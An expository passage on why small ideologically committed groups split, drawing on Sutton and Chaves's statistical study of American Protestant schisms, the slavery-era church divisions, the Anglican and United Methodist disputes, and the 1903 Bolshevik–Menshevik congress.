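# Schism and Fragmentation in Small Ideologically Committed Groups

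## What counts as a split, and what is a value-driven group?

A schism, or split, occurs when some members of a group leave or are expelled and form a rival organisation claiming the same cause. The word comes from the Greek for splitting and is used mostly in religious history, though, as Lewis and Lewis point out in *Sacred Schisms*, it fits other breakaway groups too. Splits have long occurred in small groups whose members care a great deal about a common idea, such as religious sects, utopian communities, which try to live out an ideal society in miniature, and vanguard parties, the disciplined revolutionary parties that Lenin's followers built to lead the working class. Many of these groups split, some repeatedly, even though their founders agreed on what mattered most to them. Historians and sociologists have blamed quarrels over doctrine, struggles for control of the organisation,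 rivalry between leaders, and purity spirals, in which members gain standing by making stricter demands and lose it by being moderate, so that the accepted standard keeps rising. Some very strict communities have lasted for generations, however, which complicates all of these explanations.

Weighing these explanations requires first defining what they explain. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) complain that scholars of social movements often fail to distinguish between different forms of conflict. Their subject is infighting, and an early example is the argument between Booker T. Washington, who favoured gradual progress for Black Americans, and W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted full civil rights immediately. Such an argument can continue within a movement for years without anybody leaving an organisation, in which case it is infighting but not schism.

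### Schism and the events that resemble it

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, define schism strictly. Activists must create a new national organisation and win the loyalty and resources of some congregations from an existing denomination (a national organisation of congregations). In 1936, for instance, the Presbyterian Church of America broke from the Presbyterian Church in the U.S.A. after a struggle over whether a rival board of foreign missions was legitimate. Both bodies continued to call themselves Presbyterian, and no breakaway group that Sutton and Chaves recorded changed its religious tradition, for example from Baptist to Methodist. A schism is a serious organisational failure for the parent body, but those who leave see it as the founding of what they hope will be a purer organisation.

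A split requires a rival organisation. Thousands of people left the Communist Party of Great Britain after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956, but this was not a split, because most left individually and did not join another party.

In a purge, the leadership removes members. In 1921 the Bolsheviks reviewed their whole membership and expelled roughly a quarter of it, largely for careerism, corruption or idleness. Nearly all of those expelled dropped out of party life. But expulsion can also begin a schism. The Soviet party expelled Leon Trotsky in 1927, and in 1938 his followers founded the Fourth International as a rival to the Communist International in Moscow.

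Dissolution does not count as a split, because no group remains to split from. Brook Farm, a utopian community in Massachusetts, closed in 1847 after a fire and prolonged financial trouble, and its members dispersed.

Fighting between groups requires two organisations that already exist. In the Eritrean war of independence from Ethiopia, the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) had driven the older Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) out of the country by the early 1980s. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012), a study of divided movements in civil wars, uses the word "infighting" only for violence between organisations of the same movement. The ELF had also suffered a run of defections in the 1970s, and two of the resulting groups merged to form the EPLF, but the war between the fronts was a later and separate event.

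Some groups also divide on purpose. Hutterites, Anabaptists who farm in colonies and hold their property in common, save for years to buy land for a daughter colony. When the parent colony has grown well past a hundred people, some of its families move there. Nobody has rebelled, and the new colony is not a rival. Other cases are harder to classify. In 1844 the General Conference of the American Methodists adopted a plan for dividing the church if its southern members found that necessary. The southerners left, and the northerners later repudiated the plan. Sutton and Chaves treat the division as a schism, which seems right given the quarrel behind it, although both sides had at first agreed to the plan.

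A faction is an organised subgroup that competes for control of a group from within, though writers on civil war often use the word for independent armed groups as well. Fragmentation is the repeated splitting of a group or movement into several organisations. Bakke and colleagues describe the resulting condition along three dimensions: how many independent organisations the movement has, how strong the institutions that coordinate them are, and whether power is concentrated in one organisation or divided among several of similar strength. Their scheme is useful because the number of organisations alone can mislead. A movement with ten organisations under a common council that can enforce its rules may act together better than one with three that recognise no common authority.

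The number of organisations is also a poor measure of the number of schisms. Jewish resistance in German-occupied Poland had many organisations because the political parties behind them had competed before the war. Under the shared threat of death, they came together around two fighting organisations in time for the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943.

### Values and interests

Members of a value-driven group joined mainly to bring about a state of the world they think is right, while members of an interest-driven group joined mainly to get money, office or security for themselves. These types are the two ends of a scale. A monastic order or an underground revolutionary cell is near the value-driven end, and a trading partnership or a political machine that hands out jobs for votes is near the interest-driven end. Calling a group value-driven does not imply approval, since people can sincerely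 think a monstrous state of the world is right.

Most groups fall somewhere between, partly because any group that lasts acquires property and paid posts. The denominations that Sutton and Chaves studied publish books, run missions and manage pension funds. Their clergy mostly spend a whole career inside one denomination, so a minister who disagrees with headquarters about doctrine also has a livelihood to consider. Success also attracts careerists. They joined the Bolsheviks once the party held power, which is why the 1921 purge targeted them. Leaders may also want different things from their members. Bakke and colleagues cite the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the early 1990s, in which "patriot-businessmen" raised militias on the Azerbaijani side, though most of them thought the war less important than the struggle for power in Baku. More generally, they describe each organisation in a divided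 movement as engaged in a "dual contest", for the good of the whole group and for private advantage over the other organisations.

A sincere believer may seek the leadership because he thinks the cause will fail under anyone else, so a struggle for office is not always proof of self-interest. From outside, his campaign looks much like a careerist's. The definitions depend on why people joined, which observers seldom know directly. They infer it from what the group offered recruits and what members gave up to belong.

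### Exit, voice and side payments

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what discontented members can do. They can leave (exit) or stay and argue for change (voice). A believable threat to leave makes leaders listen. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most may go first, and they are the ones who would have argued hardest. Loyalty matters in Hirschman's account because it delays exit, which gives members more time to argue for change.

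In a schism, people leave together after arguing long enough to discover who agrees with them, and unlike customers who change shops, they take the cause with them. Sutton and Chaves think a schism needs activists with a motive to found a new national body, an existing division they can exploit, and some hope that congregations will follow. What people could lose by leaving ought to matter too. A congregation that does not own its building may lose it, and its pastor may be unable to find work in another denomination. Sutton and Chaves expected centralised churches to split less for this reason but found no such effect, though their sample omitted the most centralised ones, such as the Catholic and Orthodox churches.

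Leaders who want to keep a discontented member can compromise by changing the decision he objects to, or they can keep the decision and offer him a side payment, which is a transfer of money, office or favours in exchange for his consent. Suppose that ten partners in a firm are considering a move to another city. Eight would gain 10 each and two would lose 20 each, so the gains total 80 and the losses 40. If the eight together give 25 to each of the two, the losers end up 5 ahead, the winners still keep 3.75 each, and nobody has a reason to leave. Side payments work only if the total gains exceed the total losses and the winners can transfer something both sides value.

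A party leader can use cabinet posts as side payments to hold the party together. A sect of eighty people has few offices and very little money, so its leaders may be unable to make such payments, whatever motivates its members. This complicates any comparison between believers and profit-seekers, because a group of believers that breaks up for lack of side payments may have been too poor to make them. Money also may not settle a dispute over a conviction, and some believers would take the offer as an insult.

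### What is different about small committed groups

Members of a sect or commune often live, work and worship with the same few dozen people. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser, building on Georg Simmel's work, argued that closeness makes conflict more intense. People in close relationships have more occasions for hostility and more reason to suppress it, so when they do quarrel, they bring up accumulated grievances. Closeness also makes leaving harder, because a member who walks out of a commune can lose home, work and friends at once. Strong ties may well keep a group together for longer and make any eventual split more bitter. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

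Members of a sect, unlike partners in a firm, usually cannot get a court to rule on what they are arguing about. In *Watson v. Jones* (1872), a case that grew out of a split among Presbyterians in Louisville, the US Supreme Court held that civil courts must accept the decision of a church's highest body on questions of doctrine. An underground party cannot go to court at all. The only body left to decide is usually the group's own leadership, which is normally one side of the quarrel. Some groups do answer to an outside body, as in the 1920s, when the Communist International ruled on factional disputes inside its member parties. Such a body can settle a dispute only if its rulings are obeyed. Bakke and colleagues observe that organisations in a divided movement can act with some unity where an overarching body has rules and the means to monitor and enforce them, and that states generally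 have such institutions while the movements opposing them vary widely.

Doctrine in these groups also confers authority. In a firm, the right to give orders comes from ownership or contract, so two managers can disagree about prices without challenging each other's authority. The head of a sect or vanguard party leads because followers believe he reads scripture, or history, correctly, so disputing his reading also disputes his right to lead. Sutton and Chaves distinguish two structures in large denominations. One holds religious authority, certifies clergy and sets the terms of membership, and the other runs publishing, missions and pensions. In a group of eighty, the same few people do all of this, so a quarrel about religious authority or administration soon becomes a quarrel about both. Earlier sociologists, including Roy Wallis and Steve Bruce, suggested that a religion with several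 legitimate sources of authority is more likely to split because dissenters can appeal to one source against another. Sutton and Chaves note that such accounts had lacked rigorous statistical support.

These are reasons to expect small committed groups to quarrel in a particular way, but they do not establish that small groups split more often than large ones. In the American data, larger denominations split at a higher rate, but the sample includes none with fewer than 1,000 members.

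### Counting splits

People remember the groups that split noisily. Baptist News Global reported on three Protestant denominations that had broken away since 2008 after their parent churches accepted gay clergy in relationships, and asked whether this was a major shift or just a few splits. Three cases are not enough to answer that, because we would also need to know how many churches made similar decisions and stayed whole, and those churches got less news coverage. Scholarly collections such as *Sacred Schisms* have the same problem. Their case studies cover groups that had schisms, so they can show how splits unfold but not how common splits are.

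The date of a split can be uncertain. The Anglican Church in North America formed five years after the Episcopal Church consecrated an openly gay bishop. A breakaway Presbyterian body formed after a vote on gay clergy, but planning for it had begun before the vote.

Tiny groups leave few or no records. Sutton and Chaves excluded small denominations because reference works cover their histories so poorly. They then dropped a further 1,233 of their 9,358 yearly observations from the statistical analysis because they lacked membership figures. These were mostly the early years of some denominations and the entire lives of a few very short-lived ones. They also found that the first years after a founding are the riskiest. The best available count therefore has the least data on new, small, fragile groups, which matter most for studying sects and revolutionary parties.

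A group that expels its dissenters can look united because later interviews reach only the members who agreed or kept quiet. According to Bakke and colleagues, Eritrea's liberation movement had become remarkably cohesive by the 1980s, after one front pushed out the other and absorbed its remnants.

Survival is also a poor measure of unity. Cohesion means a group's capacity to keep its members and act together, and researchers gauge it by splits, defections, infighting or survival, which can give different results. Research on communes often relies on how long each one lasted. Brook Farm fails by that measure, although no rival group ever broke away from it. American denominations rarely dissolve, but they do split. All but two of the denominations in the data that disappeared had merged with another body, so a simple survival count would record mergers, the opposite of schisms, as deaths.

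A rate per group per year avoids some of these errors. The method is to take every group in a defined population, count each year of its existence as one observation whether or not anything happened in it, and divide the number of schisms by the total:

rate = schisms ÷ group-years = 68 ÷ 9,358 ≈ 0.7% a year

The figures are those of Sutton and Chaves for 178 denominations between 1890 and 1990. Their simplest model, which gives every denomination the same constant risk, implies almost the same number, just under 0.8%. The quiet years are now in the denominator, so a loud schism weighs no more than a discreet one. A denomination that vanished after ten years contributes ten observations and is not lost from the count, and an old body no longer looks more quarrelsome than a young one merely because it has had more time to quarrel. The result also corrects an impression. Sixty-eight schisms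 in a century, about two every three years, sounds like constant upheaval, but at this rate a given denomination would go a hundred years without a schism almost half the time. (That assumes a constant risk, which Sutton and Chaves show to be false in detail.)

Rates of splitting leave out groups that nobody recorded, purges whose victims founded no new group, and breakaways that failed to win followers. Two rates are also comparable only if they share a unit. Bakke and colleagues cite a finding that rebel movements splintered in almost half of all civil wars since 1989, far above the 0.7% figure for churches. Part of the difference is probably real, but the civil-war figure counts whole wars, many of which lasted years and involved several armed groups. Comparing it with the figure for churches would require knowing how many groups there were and how many years each existed.

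## Do religious bodies split over doctrine or over control?

People who leave a church to found another nearly always explain the break by doctrine, saying that the parent body has abandoned the right view of baptism, scripture or marriage. Sociologists have doubted this account since at least 1929, when the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr published *The Social Sources of Denominationalism*. Niebuhr traced the variety of American churches to divisions of race, class and region in the surrounding society. The sociologist John Wilson built on this in 1971, arguing that a church is likely to split when a social division among its members becomes salient inside the church.

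Neither account easily explains why most churches stay whole in most years, since almost every church contains some disagreement and some social division. Roy Wallis, writing in 1979, looked instead at organisation. He thought that young churches were the most likely to split, along with churches at either extreme of centralisation. Sutton and Chaves focus more on organisational events than on structure, and see schism mostly as resistance to consolidation. Leaders consolidate when they tighten their hold on a national agency, create a new national body by founding or merger, or try to make every congregation follow one policy. The Quakers who left in 1827 objected to a growing central organisation and an oligarchic leadership. When the Plymouth Brethren divided in 1848, the theological question of who might share in communion was tied to the question of whether anyone could settle such a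 matter for all the assemblies.

A single case rarely shows which of these explanations is right. In 1939 the Methodist Episcopal Church, South, merged with two other denominations, and some of its congregations left to form the Southern Methodist Church because the merged body would include African-American congregations. This schism fits Sutton and Chaves's explanation because a merger set it off, but it also fits Niebuhr's because the objection was racial. Only a comparison of many churches over many years can show which conditions raise the risk of schism.

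### A century of American denominations

The 178 denominations and 68 schisms behind the rate of 0.7% a year also allow such a comparison. Sutton and Chaves used event-history analysis, which links each yearly observation to the facts of that year, such as membership, form of government, time since the last merger, and whether the country had recently been at war. The model assumes that the logarithm of the schism rate is a sum of these facts, each multiplied by a coefficient estimated from the data. Because of the logarithm, the effects multiply the rate, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles it and one of −0.7 roughly halves it.

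Conditions in the wider society had no detectable effect on the rate of schism. It did not rise after wars or during periods of heavy immigration, or track business failures or the share of Americans who belonged to Protestant churches. This counts somewhat against Wilson, who would expect social conflict outside the churches to show up inside them, although national figures for war and immigration are crude measures of what divided a particular church. Black denominations and those with an explicit ethnic identity, which should have been more homogeneous, split somewhat less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

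The data support Wallis more on age than on centralisation. The rate of schism was high just after a founding and then fell. It did not differ significantly between churches governed by bishops, churches governed by a hierarchy of elected assemblies, and churches whose congregations govern themselves. Running a seminary, which gives a denomination some hold over its clergy's careers, had no visible effect either. Sutton and Chaves were more surprised to find no effect from growth or centralisation in the agencies that run missions and publishing, since the histories of particular schisms are full of quarrels over those agencies. They suspect that their data may have missed the effect because they show only completed reorganisations, not attempted ones.

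Three things did matter: the time since the denomination's last founding, merger or schism, its size, and its membership of a liberal federation. The final model can be written as

rate = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 × ln Y + 0.435 × ln M − 1.225 × F)

where Y is the number of years since the denomination's founding or last merger, M is its membership in thousands, and F is 1 if it belonged to the National Council of Churches (or its predecessor, the Federal Council) and 0 if not. If the most recent event was a schism, the exponent changes by −1.653 + 0.556 × ln Y.

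For a denomination of 100,000 members outside the liberal federation, one year after a merger, ln Y is zero and ln M is ln 100, or about 4.6. The rate is therefore exp(−6.180 + 2.003), about 1.5% a year. The same denomination inside the federation would have a rate of about 0.45%. A denomination of 1,000 members outside the federation would start at 0.2%. The next table follows the larger denomination, outside the federation, through the first twenty years after the merger.

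| Years since the event | Yearly rate after a founding or merger | Yearly rate after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.74% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.54% | 0.37% |
| 20 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Schism is about five times as likely one year after a founding or merger as it is one year after a schism, and the gap closes within about twenty years. Sutton and Chaves consider this length of time meaningful because it is about how long it would take a generation that grew up with the consolidation to replace the adults who resented it.

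The evidence about mergers is weaker than this suggests. The formula gives mergers and foundings the same effect because an earlier model, which estimated them separately, found no significant difference. But that model's coefficients imply a rate of about 10% one year after a founding, 2.3% after a merger and 1.4% after a schism. The merger estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large effect or none. The theory of consolidation depends most on the claim that merging is dangerous, but the data support that claim much less firmly than the claim that new denominations are fragile.

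A tenfold increase in membership multiplies the rate of schism by about 2.7, so ten denominations of 10,000 members would together produce between three and four times as many schisms as one denomination of 100,000. Sutton and Chaves can't say whether larger denominations split more often because they contain more kinds of people or because a headquarters has trouble supervising so many congregations.

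The best evidence that belief matters is that denominations in the liberal federation split less often. Conservative federations had no similar effect, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the difference to theological liberalism, particularly its tolerance of disagreement. Baptists, Lutherans, Methodists and Presbyterians did not differ in their rates of schism. A denomination's teaching on baptism seems to have mattered less than how much dissent it tolerated on such questions. The federation's effect may not have lasted, since the denominations that have lost breakaway bodies over gay clergy since 2008 all belong to the National Council of Churches.

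All the findings of no effect need the same caution, because 68 schisms is a small number for estimating the effects of nineteen variables. The estimate for war is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from halving the rate of schism to nearly doubling it. The margin for government by bishops runs from a cut of about 70% to an increase of about 55%. The sample also leaves out Pentecostals and most members of the conservative federations. Sutton and Chaves think it likely that including the most centralised churches would have shown that centralisation prevents schism.

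### Does one split breed the next?

A widely held view is that one split leads to more. *Schism Begets Schism*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that once people start to leave a large central body, there are soon many small groups that even the first dissenters dislike. It says that Luther did not want a church of his own, yet North America now has more than forty Lutheran denominations. It advises preventing even the first schism.

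For denominations, the evidence mostly contradicts the idea that one schism leads to another. Sutton and Chaves found that a denomination was no more likely to split when others had recently done so. They also found that the rate of schism after a split, for both the parent and the body that broke away, starts at about a fifth of the rate after a founding. Sutton and Chaves suggest that this immunity is temporary and arises because the quarrelling parties are now in separate churches, so each church has less to quarrel about, and because leaders who have lived through one schism avoid proposals that might provoke another.

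A large family tree of churches is weak evidence that splits are contagious, because steady splitting alone produces many descendants over centuries. Suppose one church founded five hundred years ago had split at a steady 0.7% a year, and every church descended from it had done the same, with no mergers and no influence of one split on another. The expected number of churches today would be exp(0.007 × 500), or about 33. The real Lutheran tree grew differently, partly because immigrants from different countries founded separate churches.

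There are exceptions, and a count of denominations would tend to miss many of them because the records of small new bodies are patchy. The Presbyterian Church of America broke away in 1936, and the following year a group led by the minister Carl McIntire left it, partly over whether Christians should abstain from alcohol.

Readers of the forum post also objected that the manner of a separation matters, because organisations that agree to specialise in different work do not set off further divisions as hostile splits do. Others pointed out that a person can belong to several discussion groups but hardly to two churches or two parties. Both points suggest that immunity to further splits depends on a clean separation. When two groups keep competing for the same members and accusing each other of betrayal, as rival sects often do, the quarrel continues within both.

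### Slavery and the power to silence

Sutton and Chaves measured centralisation by a church's formal constitution, but the American quarrel over slavery suggests that this may be the wrong measure. Bishops governed both the Methodists and the Protestant Episcopal Church, but only the Methodists split. Among churches that left authority with the congregations, the Baptists split and the Disciples of Christ did not. All four churches had members who opposed slavery and members who owned slaves. Their leaders all tried to keep abolitionists quiet for fear of losing the South, but they differed in how far they could do so.

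Methodist leaders tried hard to suppress the dispute over slavery. In 1836 the General Conference, the church's national legislature, censured two abolitionist ministers, and bishops made silence about slavery a condition of holding office. But the Conference routinely accepted petitions and by custom referred them to committees that included both sides. Bishops owed their posts to the Conference and could not control its agenda. Each attempt at repression therefore brought a new protest, and in the early 1840s a group of abolitionists left and founded the Wesleyan Methodist Church. Their departure persuaded the leaders that they could lose the North as well as the South. Meanwhile, Southerners stopped asking the church to tolerate slavery and began to demand that it morally approve of it. The break came in 1844, when the Conference moved against a Georgia bishop who had become a slaveholder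 since taking office.

The Baptists had no national authority over congregations, so both sides fought over the missionary societies. After Elon Galusha signed an abolitionist letter to Southern Baptists, the national convention refused to reappoint him to its board and gave his place to a slaveholding preacher from South Carolina. This did not stop the abolitionists. Southern associations then demanded that the societies hire slaveholders, and when the leaders finally refused, the Southerners left.

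Episcopal bishops had more power. They sat as an upper house with power over the lower house's decisions, and they claimed an authority handed down from the apostles. In 1834 a mob wrecked the New York church of Peter Williams, a Black abolitionist priest, and his bishop instructed him in response to resign from the American Anti-Slavery Society and publish his resignation. When a seminary refused to admit the Black abolitionist Alexander Crummell, a bishop on its board protested, and the board declined to record his reasons for protesting. The minutes of the church's General Convention contain no petition about slavery from its founding to the Civil War.

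The Disciples had hardly any bureaucracy, but this concentrated power. Alexander Campbell, a founder of the movement, edited its leading magazine and was elected president of its missionary society every year from 1849 until his death in 1866. In 1858 the society's secretary, Isaac Errett, told Pardee Butler, an antislavery preacher in Kansas, that the society would fund him only if he kept silent on slavery. The society had earlier sent a slaveholder abroad as its first missionary, and Errett had dismissed the protests by private letter.

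Theology predicts these outcomes badly. Scholars have argued that "this-worldly" churches, which hoped to redeem society, took up abolition more readily than "other-worldly" ones concerned with the individual soul. Yet these scholars classify the Baptists and Methodists as other-worldly and the Episcopalians and Disciples as this-worldly. A church's formal constitution predicts the outcomes no better, which may be why Sutton and Chaves found that it had no effect. The outcomes seem to depend more on whether dissenters had a regular way to bring their grievance before the whole church.

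Four cases are limited evidence. The argument also risks being circular, because the clearest sign that leaders can silence people is that they succeed, though the petition rules and the standing of bishops are evidence that does not depend on the outcome. The churches differed geographically too, as the Baptists and Methodists had a small majority of their congregations in slaveholding states and the other two did not. Butler and his supporters eventually left the Disciples and formed their own sect, so Campbell and Errett prevented a large schism but not a small one.

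The comparison also complicates the idea that schism is resistance to control. The Methodist and Baptist leaders provoked dissent by trying to suppress it, as Sutton and Chaves would predict, but leaders with enough control suppressed it and kept their churches together. Schism may be most likely when leaders have enough control to provoke dissent but not enough to suppress it. The churches that stayed united had to tolerate slavery to do so. The next section considers whether tight control also holds armed groups together.

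### When the church seems to become a different church

So far doctrine has looked like a poor predictor of schism, but members had disagreed about most of the doctrines in question for decades. The social psychologist Fabio Sani studied when a disagreement becomes intolerable to the people who have it, using the Church of England's decision to ordain women as priests, which took effect in 1994.

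Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, start from a theory that people who see themselves as members of one group expect to agree on what matters to it. If a disagreement lasts, they may explain it by concluding that the other side no longer belongs to the group. Sani and Reicher analysed a video and a booklet produced for a rally by Forward in Faith, an organisation opposed to women priests. The opponents argued that women priests would change the essence of the Church, both by altering its doctrine and by cutting it off from the rest of Christianity. On this view compromise makes no sense, because the Church that could have made it no longer exists. But whether opponents meant to fight from inside or to leave depended on whether they expected to get a hearing if they stayed.

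Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, tested a model of schism on 211 Church officials who opposed women's ordination. In the model, officials who think the new rule changes something central come to believe that the Church's identity has been subverted. They then feel unable to voice dissent and stop seeing the Church as a real unit, and both make them more inclined to join a schism. The data fitted the model, but this does not establish the order of events, since officials who had already decided to leave would have reason to conclude that the Church had betrayed itself and wouldn't listen. The study also measured only intentions, and only among opponents.

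The opponents' response was less dramatic. *Movement of clergy between the churches*, a paper in the archives of the Anglican Church of Canada, counts 232 salaried clergy who resigned over the decision in 1994, about 2% of the total, and describes this as the largest exodus since 1690. About half of them are known to have become Roman Catholics, which is exit by the definition used here because they joined an existing church rather than founding a rival one. Resignations fell to 67 in 1995, 39 in 1996 and seven in 2001, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 27 February 2002 vol 380 cc1280-1W* (2002).

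Two arrangements probably helped to prevent a schism. One gave opponents a place within the Church. *The dialectic of belonging* (Jagger, 2019) describes how parishes could refuse the ministry of women priests and ask for oversight from bishops who ordained only men. Sani's model would predict that this kept people in. The other arrangement made leaving affordable. Religion News Service reported that clergy under fifty who resigned could claim a declining share of their salary for up to three years, and that older ones received two-thirds of it until their pensions began. By the end of 2001 this had cost the Church £15.8 million for 412 clergy. Unlike a usual side payment, the money went to people who would not consent, so that they could leave in good order. It also makes the count less reliable, because the *Ordination of Women (Financial Provisions) Measure 1993* required each claimant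 to declare that he would not have resigned but for his opposition to women's ordination. A priest with mixed reasons therefore had an incentive to cite that opposition.

Doctrines can also stand for other things. In *The Symbolic Politics of the Anglican Communion*, Brittain and McKinnon interviewed 70 people caught up in the later Anglican conflict over homosexuality and concluded that it was not mainly about homosexuality, or even about sex. Evangelicals, liberals and Anglo-Catholics each attached their own agenda to the issue. Opponents from different wings of the church came to share a new identity, "Anglican Orthodoxy", which formed during the quarrel and then deepened it. If that is right, the quarrel itself helps to create the camps that later separate.

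### Letting congregations keep their buildings

Most denominations make it expensive to leave. Congregations of the United Methodist Church, the largest Methodist body in the United States, hold their property under a trust clause, which normally prevents them from keeping it if they leave. The church's highest court described the clause in *Decision Number 1512* as the foundation of the ties between congregations. In 2019, after decades of conflict over homosexuality, the General Conference added paragraph 2553 to the church's *Book of Discipline*. Until the end of 2023, this paragraph allowed a congregation to leave "for reasons of conscience" and keep its buildings. According to *Study shows shift in disaffiliations*, from UM News, leaving required a two-thirds vote of the members, a majority vote of the regional conference, and certain payments. Christianity Today reported that these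 payments covered contributions owed to the denomination and pension liabilities.

A quarter of United Methodist congregations in the United States left the denomination. The Lewis Center's final report, *Twenty-Five Percent of Churches Disaffiliated from the United Methodist Church*, counts 7,631 departing congregations, with 24% of the American membership. The Center compares this with losses of under 10% in recent Lutheran and Presbyterian divisions and with the 40% that the Methodists lost over slavery. Most departures were approved in the last year before the deadline, 5,641 of 7,658 in the running tally that PBS reported in *A quarter of United Methodist churches in U.S. have left during split* (2023).

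The timing and other details suggest that many congregations had been ready to leave but lacked a way to do so. The North Georgia conference paused the process, and Christianity Today described congregations there that wanted to leave and could not. UM News noted in *Disaffiliations approved by annual conferences* that congregations in South Carolina and West Virginia left under a rule intended for closing churches. But the offer itself came out of the conflict, and a deadline can push people to leave who would otherwise have stayed. The comparison with Lutherans and Presbyterians is inconclusive because those churches also differed in their rules, regions and politics.

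The denomination's official doctrine had not changed. The same conference that allowed congregations to leave had voted down proposals to alter the traditional teaching on marriage. Christianity Today reported that those leaving complained that bishops and churches ignored this teaching and nobody enforced it. This is a dispute about control, but Sutton and Chaves describe congregations that leave because the centre tries to make them comply, whereas these left because the centre would not make others comply.

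Belief alone did not determine who left the United Methodist Church. According to Duke Today's *Congregations Hold More Diverse Views After Split in United Methodist Church* (2024), 31% of the congregations that stayed are predominantly opposed to same-sex marriage, and 24% of the pastors who stayed do not support ordaining LGBTQ clergy. These congregations and pastors broadly share the leavers' doctrine. The congregations that left were more uniform in their beliefs. Sutton and Chaves reasoned that a schism makes another less likely because it leaves both sides more homogeneous, but here that seems truer of the leavers than of the parent church.

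The social divisions Niebuhr described are visible in the United Methodist departures. The Southeast had 35% of the denomination's congregations before the departures began and 50% of those that left, and the departing congregations were disproportionately white. Sutton and Chaves had no direct measure of the regional or racial mix within a denomination, so they could not tell whether such divisions make a schism more likely. Among the United Methodists, though, race and region help to predict which congregations left. There is some doubt about how much of this was schism, because only about half of the departed congregations had joined the new, more conservative Global Methodist Church by the middle of 2023, as The Week reported in *The United Methodist Church has lost 20% of U.S. congregations in schism*. Sutton and Chaves's method would record one schism here, just as it would if fifty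 congregations had left, so their rates don't measure what share of a denomination leaves in a schism.

### From denominations to small groups

Applying the denominational findings to a sect or a revolutionary cell is a large extrapolation. For a group of 80 people one year after its founding, the formula gives a rate of about 0.07% a year, or one schism in some 1,400 group-years, which is implausibly low given the history of small sects. The sample contains no groups that small, and the effect of size may not run in the same direction among them.

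Schism also works differently in small groups. A denominational schism needs congregations that already have their own members, minister and bank account and can transfer them to another headquarters. A group of 80 usually has no such units, so its dissenters must find one another and build a new organization, which ought to make schism harder. But a group with few buildings or pensions has little to keep members from leaving, and founding a new one may take no more than a meeting room and a newsletter. The United Methodist case suggests that many leave when leaving becomes easy, and it is always easy to leave a small group without communal property.

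The effect of a recent founding probably applies to small groups too, since a new group of any size has untested rules and leaders whom members are not yet used to obeying. The psychological findings may apply best, because they concern individuals rather than central organizations. Like an English priest, a member of a tiny sect can conclude that the group has betrayed itself and that nobody will listen to him, and in a small group he can find out within a week whether anybody will. Sani's subjects, however, belonged to a national church with bishops, law and money to soften the conflict.

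Direct research on small groups is thin. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (2006) points out that psychologists had studied almost exclusively why people leave groups one at a time, and that the best-known model of group development ends with the group disbanding and ignores the possibility that it splits into several new ones. The distinction matters because, in the experiments of *When "we" leave "them"* (2019), the attitudes that predicted leaving alone differed from those that predicted support for a schism. *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, bears most directly on value-driven groups. In its pilot studies, people more committed to a goal were also more willing to support a schism. Denominational data could hardly have shown this, since they record what churches did rather than how much their members cared.

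## Why do vanguard parties and militant organisations keep splitting?

Revolutionary parties offer better evidence about small groups than most sects do, because they kept minutes of their debates and published their quarrels. They did this because they believed that a correct programme would help decide the course of history. The best-known quarrel divided the Russian Marxists into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, and we can follow it almost vote by vote.

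### The congress of 1903

The Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party (RSDLP) held its second congress in the summer of 1903, starting in Brussels and finishing in London. The police had arrested most of the leaders after the first congress, in 1898, so the second had to found the party again. Most delegates supported *Iskra* ("The Spark"), an underground newspaper with six editors abroad, among them Vladimir Lenin, Yuly Martov and the older theorist Georgy Plekhanov. Some delegates had two votes, for a total of 51. In *Account of the Second Congress of the R.S.D.L.P*, written in September 1903 for personal acquaintances and published only after his death, Lenin (1927) gave about 33 of these votes to the Iskra supporters. Five belonged to the Bund, an organisation of Jewish workers, and the other 13 to smaller groups and to waverers whom the Iskra supporters called the Marsh. His account is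 partisan and he quotes some votes from memory, but it agrees with the minutes on the main ones.

The Iskra supporters divided openly over who counted as a party member. Lenin's draft required members to accept the programme, give money and take part in a party organisation. Martov wanted to admit people who worked under the direction of a party organisation without joining it. According to the minutes, *Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party Second Congress*, Lenin argued that under police rule it was already almost impossible to tell those who talked from those who worked, and that the party had to answer for everyone who used its name. The delegate Kostrov replied that many of the workers who handed out leaflets and went to prison belonged to no committee, so Lenin's rule would leave the party with "generals without an army". Leon Trotsky argued that the rule would keep out the wrong people,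 because student societies lasted for years and could easily enrol, while broad workers' organisations kept breaking up under strikes and migration.

The congress rejected Lenin's wording by 28 votes to 23 and adopted Martov's by 28 to 22, with one abstention. Lenin had told the delegates that he did not consider the difference a matter of life and death for the party. He and Martov agreed on how much of the programme members had to accept, a question that looks at least as important to an outsider. A delegate called Akimov moved that they need accept only its basic propositions, and mentioned that the Marxists Kautsky and Adler had disagreed about a programme and stayed in the same party. Martov, Trotsky and Plekhanov opposed the amendment, and it failed.

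Four sessions later the congress discussed co-option, the power of a committee to add members to itself. Martov's fairly loose rule passed by 26 votes to 24, and Lenin's attempt to tighten it failed by 27 to 22. In 1904 Lenin explained that losing the vote on membership had made tighter control over appointments more urgent. The loss "broke the pot", he wrote, and he had to bind it with a "double knot". In his view Martov had shown himself an opportunist on a theoretical question, and Martov's alliance with Iskra's opponents could now choose the people who ran the party.

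The alliance then fell apart. According to the RSDLP minutes, the congress voted 25 to 17 in the same session to make the League, a body close to Iskra, the party's sole organisation abroad. This in effect abolished the rival Union of Russian Social-Democrats Abroad, and its two delegates, Akimov and Martynov, refused to vote from then on. Akimov complained that the majority was turning a party congress into a factional one and that it wanted the minority to disappear. The Bund then asked for recognition as the sole representative of Jewish workers in the party. The congress refused by 41 to five, with five abstentions, and the Bund's delegates announced that the Bund was leaving the party.

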